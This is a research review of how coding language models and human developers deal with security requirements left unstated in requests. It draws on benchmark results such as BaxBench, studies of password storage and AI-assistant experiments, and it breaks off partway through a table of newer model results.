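# What coding models infer from vague nonfunctional requirements such as security

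## What a request for code leaves unsaid, and how the result is scored

Large language models write code from requests in ordinary language. Some products return a single block of code, while others, called coding agents, read a project's files, run commands and edit the project over many steps. The request usually describes what the program should do, which software engineers call a functional requirement. A nonfunctional requirement concerns how well or how safely the program works, such as its speed, its behaviour on bad input (robustness), its handling of personal data (privacy) or its resistance to attack (security). Requests often leave these out, but the model still has to produce code, and that code will suit some users and some attackers better than others.

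Security engineers try to settle security requirements in advance with a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and against which attacks. When nobody has stated one, a reader can often infer it from the code. For example, a program that trusts all its input makes sense only if strangers won't use it. The inferred model is the implicit threat model of the code's author, human or machine. Researchers have studied implicit threat models mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic scoring, so their findings depend heavily on how they word the tasks and what they count as secure.

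### An upload page for photographs

A web page where people can upload a photo and share it is about as ordinary as such requests get. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, include nearly the same task in a benchmark of web backends, the parts of websites that run on the server. Their specification adds that browsers should display the images and not offer them for download. For this one small application they list five possible weaknesses. The numbers come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of software and hardware weakness types. On an upload page, the five would look roughly like this:

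- CWE-22, path traversal: the page saves each file under the name that the visitor supplies, and a name containing "../" lands the file outside the upload folder, perhaps on top of the program itself.
- CWE-434, dangerous file types: the "photo" is really a script, and the server runs it.
- CWE-79, cross-site scripting: the upload carries code that runs in the browser of the next person who looks at it.
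- CWE-284, improper access control: anyone can open or overwrite anyone else's pictures.
- CWE-703, unhandled exceptional conditions: a damaged or empty file crashes the page.

The request mentions none of these, and the list is incomplete. A visitor could fill the disk with enormous files (CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption), a weakness that Vero and colleagues list for their image converter but not for their image-sharing page. The list also omits privacy. Phone photographs often contain the coordinates where they were taken, which a careful developer might remove before publishing them.

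Which of these protections the program needs depends on facts that the model does not have. A login system would be a nuisance for someone who wants to move holiday pictures from a phone to a laptop over a home network and will delete the script the same evening. If a hospital ward wants to share photographs of wounds, access control matters most, and the most likely intruder may be a curious colleague with a valid account. A public site needs nearly everything on the list. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, used a security manual that grades each application by exposure, sensitive data and impact, and the grade determines which requirements apply. The benchmark tasks did not include these facts, so Farinha assigned the medium grade to all of them.

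The model should not add every protection it can, because each one lengthens the code and can make it reject input that the user wanted it to accept.

### Two reasons for a missing protection

Suppose the model's upload page saves files under whatever name the visitor supplies. In Farinha's terms, this is a capability failure if the model could not have written a working check on file names even when asked. It is a specification failure if the model could have written the check but did not infer that anyone wanted it.

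A vulnerable page looks the same and gets the same score whether the model couldn't write a safe one or the request didn't ask for one. If a benchmark finds 40 vulnerable pages in 100, that number doesn't show how many of the 40 would have been safe if the request had been more complete. But a capability failure calls for a better model or a tool that does the job for it, while a specification failure calls for a more complete request or a model that asks about missing requirements.

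An obvious experiment is to repeat the request with the protection spelled out. If the check now appears, the earlier omission was probably a specification failure. But models give different answers to the same request from one run to the next, so a single changed answer means little. A sentence that names and explains path traversal may also teach the model about the risk, so a model that had never connected file names with path traversal would improve too. In the holiday pictures example, the missing check is arguably no failure at all, but a benchmark with a fixed list of weaknesses will count it as one.

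### Five ways of asking

Most of the experiments keep the programming task fixed and vary what the request says about security. A silent prompt says only what the code should do. A generic reminder adds a general phrase, such as BaxBench's "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." BaxBench's oracle reminder keeps that sentence and adds the names and catalogue descriptions of the scenario's weaknesses, including all five listed above for the photo page. Vero and colleagues call this wording unrealistic, since a developer could seldom anticipate the tests, and use it to estimate the most that prompting alone can achieve.

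With self-identified risks, the model has to name the likely weaknesses before it writes the code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a coding agent pick the relevant entries from a list of CWE types, then implement the feature with those in mind. The list contains every type that the benchmark covers, so the agent can recognise a risk without having to recall it. Written requirements, finally, state the protections that the application must have. Someone selects them from a standard or a policy without seeing the tests.

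| Wording | What it adds to the functional request | What the person asking must know |
|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | Nothing | Nothing about security |
| Generic reminder | A general phrase about security | That security matters here |
| Self-identified risks | An instruction to name likely weaknesses first | That security matters here |
| Oracle reminder | The weaknesses that the tests check | What the tests contain |
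| Written requirements | The protections that apply to this application | Which rules apply, or where to look them up |

The experiments don't fit these labels neatly. The ordinary setting in Zhao and colleagues' study includes a light reminder to consider security, so it is not silent, and the study found insecure code despite that reminder. Other prompts only appear silent. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in an older benchmark whose prompt says that the function returns -1 if an index is out of bounds. That sentence reads as a description of what the function does, but it dictates the bounds check that the task is supposed to test. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), one revised prompt imports a safe file-sending function in place of the riskier one in the original. A model may pass such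 tasks without inferring anything about attackers.

### Three ways of scoring security

Static analysis, in which a program inspects the code without running it, takes the least effort. Bandit looks for known bad patterns in Python, Semgrep applies pattern rules to many languages, and CodeQL can also trace how data flows from one function to another. What these tools miss varies greatly with the tasks. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit over code from three models. On 140 short Python tasks, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, and the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those failures.

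The flags the analysers did raise were not very informative either. Among the working BaxBench applications from the strongest of the three models, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of those flagged and 41.0% overall. This is partly because the most frequent warning was about a server listening on all network addresses, which the task explicitly required. Such a rule relies on an assumption about deployment, and the analyser applies the rule whether or not the assumption holds.

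A clean report is also weak evidence. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had a language model look for weaknesses in 654 Python samples in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had found any, and then try to exploit them. The model obtained at least partial evidence of a working exploit in 95 samples, or 14.53%. This figure is not a reliable rate for everyday generated code, because the samples came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable programs, and the same small model both proposed the weaknesses and wrote the attacks.

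Overall percentages can hide a static analyzer's errors. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation and Vulnerability Detection*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 samples by hand, and the reviewers found 61% of them secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure, but its verdicts matched the reviewers' labels in only 65% of cases. The totals were close because its false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out. CodeQL rated 80% of the samples secure and matched the labels in 61% of cases.

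CodeQL does much better when its queries target the specific weakness being tested. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), it agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 outputs using such queries, which had already been corrected after an earlier manual check. So a static score can work for one known weakness, but on some of these benchmarks it seems close to useless for judging whether a program is secure in general.

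The alternative is to run the program and attack it. A successful exploit proves that the weakness is there. Vero and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on security because a program can withstand a particular attack and still have the weakness. Their attacks cover 13 weakness types in all and an average of 3.3 per scenario, so a program can also pass with many weaknesses that were never tested.

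Executed tests also reflect the test writer's opinion about what the developer wanted. In one task from Wang and colleagues, the model must write a function named getPickleData that returns "deserialized data". Pickle is Python's own format for stored objects, and a malicious pickle can execute commands when a program loads it. To pass the tests, the function must therefore accept data in JSON, a plain-text format, and reject a valid pickle. A model that takes the function's name literally fails both requirements. The test writer's choice is sound if the data come from strangers, but pickle is common practice when a program reads back only files that it wrote itself, and the request does not specify which situation applies.

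The remaining method is to have another language model judge the code. The model can consider context that a pattern rule ignores, but it normally reads the code without running it, and its judgments need to be checked against a standard. Human experts can be an unreliable standard. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to label the same 50 programs, defining a secure program as one with no vulnerability exploitable in the context of the task. The engineers agreed on 33 programs, and in 15 of the 17 disagreements the same engineer accepted the program while the other did not. The model agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the engineers agreed with each other (66%).

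The reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, compared with 0.36 for the two engineers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The studies differed in the code, the people and the question they had to answer. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers only had to decide whether one named weakness was present, while the engineers had to decide for themselves which attacks counted. Much of the engineers' disagreement was plausibly about the threat model rather than the code.

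### Counting working code and secure code together

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a security score means little until someone has checked that the program works. Two rates combine the checks. Let N be the number of attempts, F the number that pass the functional tests, and B the number that pass both the functional and the security tests. Then:

correct-and-secure rate = B / N

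secure share among correct = B / F

The first equals the second multiplied by F / N, the share of attempts that work. Fu and colleagues introduced both in 2024 as secure-pass@k and secure@k-pass, where k is the number of attempts the model gets. The definitions above use k = 1. Zhao and colleagues defend this as the realistic case because people who give an agent a task typically want correct code straight away.

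The two rates can part company, as some invented numbers show:

| Invented case | Attempts | Working | Working and secure | Correct-and-secure rate | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Same model, generic reminder | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30% | 75% |
| More capable model, silent prompt | 100 | 80 | 40 | 40% | 50% |

In the second row, the reminder raises the secure share from 50% to 75%, but the developer gets no more usable programs than before. In the third row, the developer gets ten more usable programs from a model whose working code is no more likely to be secure than the old model's. The secure share is the better measure of what models infer because it excludes code that doesn't work. But the 40 programs that still work in the second row may simply be the easy ones, in which case the higher share doesn't reflect more attention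 to security. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by comparing shares only on tasks solved in every setting being compared.

Lunghi and colleagues gave a model analyser warnings while it wrote BaxBench applications. The proportion of applications that were successfully exploited fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. The proportion that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, because the model followed a warning about network addresses and made its servers unreachable to both the tests and the attacks. The proportion that were both correct and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Among correct applications, the secure share was 59% without the warnings and 60% with them.

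*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) applied joint scoring to three methods meant to make models write safer code. SVEN steers a model by adding a learned prefix to the input. SafeCoder retrains the model on examples of secure code. PromSec repeatedly has a model repair its code and rewrites the prompt accordingly, until an analyser finds no more problems. Earlier evaluations had measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. Tessa and colleagues scored the same outputs for both, using executable tests, a model judge (GPT-4o) and two analysers on an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

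| Share of expected outputs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Secure and working according to the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Not working | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Broken code explains much of the gap, but not all of it. Even if CodeQL rated every one of SVEN's non-working outputs secure, 20.3% of all outputs would still have run and been rated secure, compared with 5.8% that passed the tests. So at least 14.5% of outputs ran and were rated secure but failed a test.

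CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated one PromSec output secure even though it crashed as soon as the tests called it. The task was to read data from a web request, and the program treated the request as a different kind of object from the one specified. Joint tests can also reject sound code. PromSec's code for generating an encryption key was sound, but it failed because it was a loose script and the tests could not find the function that the task had named.

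The absolute scores are a poor guide to current models. The methods ran on CodeGen, CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5, and weak models fail functional tests with or without a security method. The mid-sized CodeGen solves only 14.0% of a standard set of short problems at the first attempt, and 11.7% with SVEN added. The joint scores also leave out the untreated models, so they don't show whether the methods helped. Fu and colleagues had made that comparison for SVEN in 2024. On the older measure, which ignores whether the code works, SVEN scored 71.91% and beat the untreated model by 18 percentage points. When the code had to be both correct and secure, SVEN scored 29.14% and its lead fell to 3 points.

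## What developers assume, ask for and believe they received

In the 2010s, researchers in usable security, the field that studies how people cope with security technology, tested how programmers handle requests that don't mention security. Much like the benchmarks, their experiments used one programming task, worded with and without a sentence about protection. The programmers had to guess what was wanted, as models do now. Developers who use an AI assistant write the requests instead, so researchers can record what they ask for and whether they notice what is missing from the answer.

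### Twenty students and a registration form

Naiakshina and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn a working day to write the registration code for a university social network. The web pages and database already existed, and the students had to connect them and save each new user's password. If a program saves passwords as typed, anyone who copies the database can read them, so the standard practice is to save a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. The program should also add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two users with the same password get different hashes.

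Ten students had instructions that asked for secure storage. The other ten had the same task without that request and were told, as a cover story, that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group worked with Spring, a framework with optional built-in password hashing. The other half worked with JSF, which leaves hashing to the developer. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7 and considered it secure at 6, the level of good industry practice. Nobody earned the last point, which required a newer kind of hash that needs a lot of memory.

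None of the ten students who did not get the request protected the passwords. In the other group, seven hashed them, and four of those seven reached 6 points. The three who did not hash them scored zero, and one of them explained, "I'm lazy."

In the interviews afterwards, nine of the ten students who had stored plain text showed at least a basic understanding of hashing, and six showed a deeper one, so ignorance doesn't explain the first result. Eight said that the task hadn't required secure storage or that they hadn't known it was a requirement. One student in the other group couldn't explain hashing correctly but still scored 6 by using Spring's ready-made function. In an earlier pilot, some students who hadn't been asked for secure storage went back and added it after reading questions about password storage in the exit questionnaire.

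In Farinha's terms, the pilot episode is a very clear specification failure, because the same people wrote the protection once something suggested it was wanted. But six of the ten students who received the request still scored below 6 points, so some of them had a capability failure, or at least didn't try very hard.

The study was small, with five students in each combination of framework and wording, all from one university. The cover story may also have led some students to leave security out. One did so because "the purpose of the study is not about security", which was a reasonable inference from what the researchers had said.

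### A client who pays

Several students said they would have done better work for a company. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) extended the experiment to 40 students and found the same pattern. Of the 20 who were not asked for security, none protected the passwords, though two tried and gave up. Of the 20 who were asked, 12 added at least some protection. Of the 28 students who added no protection, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer.

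In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested whether that was true or an excuse. They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired Java freelancers to finish the registration page of a sports photo site. They offered 100 or 200 euros, and about half of the contracts asked for secure password storage. Forty-three freelancers delivered, and the researchers excluded one from the comparison because that person suspected a study.

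| First submission | Hashed, with the request | 6 points, with the request | Hashed, without the request | 6 points, without the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (2017) | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Freelancers (2019) | 13 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Having a real client may have helped a little. Four freelancers hashed passwords without being asked, compared with none of the students, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The request itself had a statistically significant effect. The standard for "hashed" is also low, since it includes a single round of MD5, a long outdated method so fast that an attacker can test billions of guesses.

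When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the supposed start-up wrote back and asked whether they could also store them securely. Of the eighteen freelancers who got this message, twelve then hashed the passwords, typically within a few hours. One answered "Sure, it's a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. Only four of the eighteen reached 6 points. Three used reversible encryption, and three used Base64. One of the Base64 users argued that "the clear password is not visible". Base64 does hide a password from someone glancing at the database, but anyone can decode it with a standard tool.

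The follow-up message therefore showed that many freelancers could add protection but hadn't inferred that the client wanted it. Even after the client said "securely", some took the word to mean protection from a casual onlooker, while the researchers meant protection from a thief with the whole database. A vague security requirement doesn't specify the attacker, even when everyone agrees that security is required.

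Freelancers may still not represent the profession well. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) adds 36 developers employed by companies, who knew they were in a study. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either the students or the freelancers. The instruction to store passwords securely still made a significant difference to their solutions.

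### Writing the specification first

In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) tested whether programmers are less likely to forget security if they plan before coding. They recruited 138 developers from an online platform. In the scenario, the developers had to write the password storage for an application, and their boss trusted their judgment. Roughly half had to write a specification first, in any form they liked. Nobody told either group to make the code secure.

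Planning helped slightly. On the same 7-point scale, the 61 developers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03 and the other 77 averaged 0.47. Only 53 of the 138 scored above zero. Two reached 6 points, both in the group that had to write a specification. The comparison is somewhat less clear because 43 of the 77 said they had made a plan anyway, though some may have written it only when the researchers asked for it.

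Fifteen developers thought that storing a password included checking that it had a suitable mix of letters, numbers and symbols, and they did little else to protect it. They seem to have applied a rule meant for people choosing passwords to the code that stores them. Hallett and colleagues also asked which threats the developers had considered. The developers often listed sensible threats, but their code didn't defend against them, partly because their knowledge of good practice was out of date.

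### The first studies with AI assistants

Two experiments with Codex, an early OpenAI code model, still turn up in most discussions of AI and secure programming. Their results differ somewhat, and neither experiment tested anything close to a current assistant.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, some with Codex and some without, then searched the code for weaknesses by hand. According to the summary in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), the students with Codex produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others, and their code was more often functionally correct. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were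 more likely to overestimate its security, according to the summary in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

The studies used different Codex models and different mixes of people, so there may be no single explanation, but the tasks probably matter. In a C program that manages its own memory, many security bugs are also ordinary bugs that can crash the program, so a tool that helps people write working code may also help with security. On a task that is mainly about security, a program can work correctly with the wrong protection or none. In a third study, by Asare and colleagues, 25 people wrote C code with and without GitHub Copilot, and the study found a security benefit only on the more complex problem.

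Jost and colleagues' own experiment is much larger. They recruited 159 freelancers to build a small site in Python where users register, log in, and add or delete links to their web pages. One group worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. They asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working submissions for five weaknesses.

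| Share of working submissions with the weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection (the database runs a visitor's input as a command) | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Submissions written without AI avoided an average of 1.81 of the five weaknesses, compared with 2.07 for those written with the free version and 2.26 for those written with the paid one. The differences were not statistically significant. People with more programming experience tended to score higher, but those who reported security experience did no better than the rest.

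The rows differ more than the averages do. Most of the apparent benefit is in password storage and SQL injection, which are the textbook cases. Almost nobody in any group dealt with cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send an unintended request, such as one to delete all of their links. A developer who tries out the finished site won't notice that the protection is missing. These results don't establish what Gemini does by default, because the researchers collected only the code and a survey, and couldn't tell whether the assistant had added password hashing unprompted or the developers had asked for it.

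### Prompts written by people who knew that security counted

Mousavi and colleagues did collect the prompts. Their 44 professional developers each completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and knew that the researchers would evaluate both function and security. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count unread messages in a Gmail inbox, using Google's system for granting access without sharing a password.

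Copilot made the harder task much easier. With it, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program working, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no program in either condition met every item on the reviewers' security checklist. In the connection task, no program checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server it meant to reach, so an attacker with a certificate for a different server could impersonate the right one. The checklist is demanding, and a developer might reasonably skip some of the Gmail items in a program for personal use. Skipping the certificate check is harder to excuse, because the point of that task was to make a secure connection.

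Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately. One told Copilot to act as a security expert and received code that accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. Copilot fixed the problem when the developer asked it to check again from a security point of view. The second developer got the Gmail program working, asked for a security review and received a list of recommendations, including safer storage for credentials, but left the task without acting on any of them.

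The researchers later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol, but only 42% of the missing certificate checks. On the Gmail task, it didn't mention three of the missing protections. So the shortfall came partly from what the developers hadn't asked for, but a general request didn't eliminate it.

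After each task, the developers rated whether they had solved it securely, and they said they hadn't in only 11 of 88 cases. Using Copilot made no significant difference to these ratings. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues reported may therefore have less to do with AI than with how hard it is to notice that a protection is missing.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini's command-line coding tool. The tasks contained no security requirements. They included an endpoint for updating a user's profile and a bug that mixed up different users' uploaded files. Although the interview had just covered security, none of the 14 put a security requirement in the first prompt (one passage of the paper implies that two did). The engineers had said they didn't fully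 trust AI with security-sensitive code, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. One said that AI often focuses on function and readability and doesn't provide security by default. So they can't simply have assumed that the tool would handle security.

Two engineers each found a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One read the profile code and saw that it took the user's identity from the request itself, which would let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the tool whether any security concerns remained and learned about a way to overload the service. Neither years of experience nor experience with AI tools predicted who would look for problems. Two successes among 14 people are too few to establish much of a pattern, but the study does show that developers can know about a risk without writing it into a prompt.

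### Conversations outside the laboratory

Study participants know they are being observed, and researchers set most of their tasks. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) instead examined 82,843 real conversations in which ChatGPT had produced code between April 2023 and May 2024. A language model sorted the English messages by purpose and labelled 21 opening messages as requests about secure coding, compared with thousands about generating code or fixing bugs. In the 1,214 English conversations where an analyser had flagged ChatGPT's code, the language model labelled only six follow-up messages as being about secure coding.

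These counts are probably too low. The model usually assigned only the most likely purpose, so a request for "a secure login page" could be counted as code generation. Users also never saw the analyser's warnings, so their silence doesn't show that they knew about a flaw and ignored it. And in 2023 many people used ChatGPT's chat window for short scripts, some of which needed no protection. Even so, security would have to come up many times more often than the counts suggest to be a normal part of a request.

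*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) used a keyword search to find 102 shared conversations between developers and ChatGPT that mention software security, so the count doesn't measure how often the subject comes up. In at least one conversation, ChatGPT brought up security first, warning the user about unsafe input.

In the real conversations, ChatGPT sometimes imported modules that don't exist. Khanmohammadi and colleagues read the English conversations that mentioned such modules and found none in which the user suspected that the module was invented. Users typically reported the error message and asked for help with it. A missing access check usually causes no error, so users have even less reason to suspect a problem.

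### Asking, wanting and accepting

Adding a sentence about security takes little effort, and models respond to one as people do. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an explicit instruction cut reported findings by about a third. The studies give good evidence that developers seldom add such a sentence, even professionals who know the risks and know that somebody will assess the result. They give much weaker evidence about what those developers want, because the scores measure code against the researchers' checklist and the attackers the researchers chose to consider.

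One reason security goes unmentioned is that each side expects the other to bring it up. Students in the 2017 study assumed that a company would have a supervisor or security expert who would ask for it. Freelancers expected the client to ask, and one answered the follow-up message with "I cannot find it in requirements". A client without technical knowledge may assume that a professional will handle security without being asked. Developers who prompt an assistant are now in the client's position, and they leave out the security request they used to expect from clients.

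Another reason is that people can want a result without knowing what to ask for. Anyone who signs up for a website wants nobody else to read their password, but it takes training to know to ask for a salted hash. The gap is wider for the Gmail task, where many of the developers had perhaps never heard the names of the missing protections. People in this position can describe what they are afraid of more easily than they can name a defence, but a request to "make it secure" does neither.

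Asking developers afterwards what they would have wanted can provide useful information. One student said that medical data would have brought other requirements, and another said that a security company would have cared about plain-text passwords. Both answers describe a threat model that depends on facts missing from the task. But people also tend to give the respectable answer. In the freelancer study, 30 participants said that they store passwords securely without being told to, but 14 of them had at first submitted insecure code. Asking developers about "security" may partly create the preference they then state.

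The code developers accept is the easiest evidence to record, since every finished session leaves some behind, but it is probably the worst guide to what they want. Many developers accepted flaws they couldn't see. One freelancer in Jost and colleagues' study trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it. Others accepted a flaw because of the setting. An engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study was satisfied with the output there but said, "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". If a company trained or tuned a model as though developers approved of all the code they accepted, both cases would count in favour of leaving the protection out.

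Sometimes the person accepting the code knows what is missing and has decided to do without it. When the supposed start-up offered 100 euros, 12 of 18 freelancers accepted the job if it had no security requirement, and 11 of 31 accepted if it had one. At 200 euros, the figures were 11 of 14 and 14 of 20. One freelancer asked for another 20 euros to add the hashing. Writing the extra code takes far less effort with an AI assistant, but somebody still has to read and maintain it, so a developer may sensibly leave it out of a script that will run once on a home computer. A few users in the ChatGPT conversations deliberately asked for vulnerable code, such as an example of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, so a model that quietly fixed the flaw would not have given them what they asked for.

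## Web backends requested with three different security reminders

BaxBench, the benchmark that contains the photo-sharing page, tests fairly directly what changes when a prompt mentions security, which developers may rarely do. Vero and colleagues pose its tasks with no security reminder, with a generic reminder, and with an oracle reminder that names the weaknesses the tests will check.

The benchmark has 28 scenarios, each a small server application such as a login service, a forum or a program that turns PDFs into text. Models write each application in 14 frameworks (ready-made code for building web applications) across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. The request consists of a short description and a formal list of endpoints (the addresses at which the application responds), including the data each endpoint takes and returns. Most applications have only one or two endpoints.

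Security experts wrote the tests. The evaluation software starts the finished application in an isolated container, sends it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and then attacks it. The tests interact with the application almost entirely through its web interface, so the same exploit can be run against applications written in Go or Python. The tests can also inspect the server's files, database and resource use, for example to confirm that an attack reached a file outside the permitted folder.

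A web backend usually receives requests from strangers, so even the prompt that doesn't mention security contains a clue about who might attack. These prompts therefore leave less open than a request for a script does.

### A calculator that runs whatever it receives

One scenario is a calculator. A visitor sends an arithmetic expression as text, such as "(2 + 3) * 4", and the server returns the result. Handling brackets and the order of operations correctly takes some programming, but Python's built-in function `eval` does it all in one line, because an arithmetic expression is also valid Python. JavaScript's `eval` does the same.

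`eval` runs any Python expression, not just arithmetic. If a visitor submits `__import__("os").system("rm -rf data")`, the server will delete the folder called "data". This is code injection (CWE-94), and it gives the visitor every permission that the program has. A safe calculator breaks the text into numbers and operators, computes the result, and rejects everything else, which may take thirty lines instead of one. Both versions return 20 for the expression above, so testing them with ordinary sums won't reveal the difference.

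To choose the longer version without being told, a model has to infer that some users will submit code instead of arithmetic, and that the server's owner doesn't want that code to run. It also has to guess that the owner would rather return an error for unexpected input than try to interpret it. These are plausible assumptions for a web service. In a script for someone's own laptop, though, the only person who can attack the calculator already controls the laptop, so `eval` is a reasonable choice.

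A partial solution is to check that the text contains only digits, brackets and operators before passing it to `eval`. The deletion command fails this check because it contains letters. But `9**9**9`, a tower of powers in Python, uses only permitted characters and would tie up the processor for a long time. The program also needs to handle division by zero, which a visitor could enter by mistake.

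Models seem to have learned to guard against the best-known attack much better than against lesser-known ones. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new tests and exploits for the BaxBench scenarios, and ran them on programs from a range of models. Of the 222 working calculator programs, 96.8% resisted attempts to run system commands. Only 63.1% withstood an attempt to exhaust the server's resources, and 37.8% passed the tests for input validation and for handling exceptional conditions.

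Their results for a recipe-sharing site are even more lopsided. Of 122 working versions, 95.9% resisted SQL injection, which targets the database, but only 37.7% resisted cross-site scripting, which lets one visitor attack another. The freelancers who worked with Gemini also left far more cross-site scripting vulnerabilities than SQL injection ones.

The usual way of writing a database query in a modern framework already prevents SQL injection, so a model that copies common practice gets the protection without assuming anything about attackers. It would therefore be a stretch to conclude that the models had thought about database attackers and forgotten the others. For the same reason, a missing protection is somewhat better evidence about a model's implicit threat model than a present one.

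### The 2025 models

When Vero and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working backends, succeeding on about 60% of the tasks. On average across the models, exploits worked against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests. The models performed worse in less popular frameworks.

The generic reminder helped reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but didn't significantly help the others. This may be because the intermediate steps let a model work out what could go wrong with the particular application. But the reasoning models were also better at programming, so they may have been more able to add a protection without breaking the program.

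Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without such steps, shows how a reminder can work and still gain the developer very little. The published rates cover 351 of the tasks. With the silent, generic and oracle prompts, 53.6%, 45.5% and 41.0% of the programs were correct, and 32.9%, 34.5% and 35.4% were both correct and secure. Per 1,000 attempts, that comes to:

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 1,000 attempts | Working | Working and secure | Working but exploited | Secure share among correct |
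|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | 536 | 329 | 207 | 61% |
| Generic reminder | 455 | 345 | 110 | 76% |
| Oracle reminder | 410 | 354 | 56 | 86% |

The oracle reminder cut the number of exploitable programs by 151, from 207 to 56, but the number of secure ones rose by only 25 because 126 fewer programs worked at all. These are net changes, so they don't show how many exploitable programs became secure or how many secure programs broke.

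Whether this is progress depends on what happens to the broken programs. A developer who wants a usable backend on the first attempt has gained almost nothing. But people usually notice a broken program and send it back, while a working program with a vulnerability may go online. Someone responsible for a company's security might therefore prefer 126 broken programs to 126 exploitable ones, even though the correct-and-secure rate counts both as failures.

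### Where a reminder was enough

In two scenarios, Logger and Forum, a reminder turned mostly insecure answers into mostly secure ones. Logger records messages. A visitor can forge a log entry by sending a message that contains a line break followed by text that looks like a second entry, such as a successful administrator login. Anyone who reads the log may mistake the forgery for a real event. A forum has a similar problem with posts containing code that could run in a reader's browser.

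The logger and the forum both store text from visitors and display it unchanged, which the functional description seems to require. The standard protections are short and require no changes to the rest of the program. The logger has to replace line breaks, and the forum has to convert a few special characters so that the browser displays them as text. Making the calculator safe, by contrast, requires replacing the line that performs the calculation.

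Logger and Forum are probably the best examples of specification failure in BaxBench. Vero and colleagues see a role for post-training, the later stage of training in which a company shapes how a model responds to requests. If the model already has the security knowledge, better training could make it apply that knowledge by default, so developers wouldn't have to remember to include a reminder. This argument fits Logger and Forum well, but the overall results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that a model trained to behave as though every prompt contained a reminder might also break more programs. It would also add protections for people who don't need them, such as the owner of the laptop calculator.

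### The same prompts with newer models

By October 2026 the public BaxBench leaderboard had results on all three prompts for Claude Opus 4.5, run with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for its intermediate reasoning. The correct-and-secure rates that Farinha took from it are 0.561 with the silent prompt, 0.661 with the generic reminder and 0.686 with the oracle reminder. Over 392 tasks, the rates correspond to these counts:

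| Claude Opus 4.5, 392 tasks | Working | Working and secure | Working but exploited | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | 338 | 220 | 118 | 65% |
| Generic reminder | 332 | 259 | 73 | 78% |
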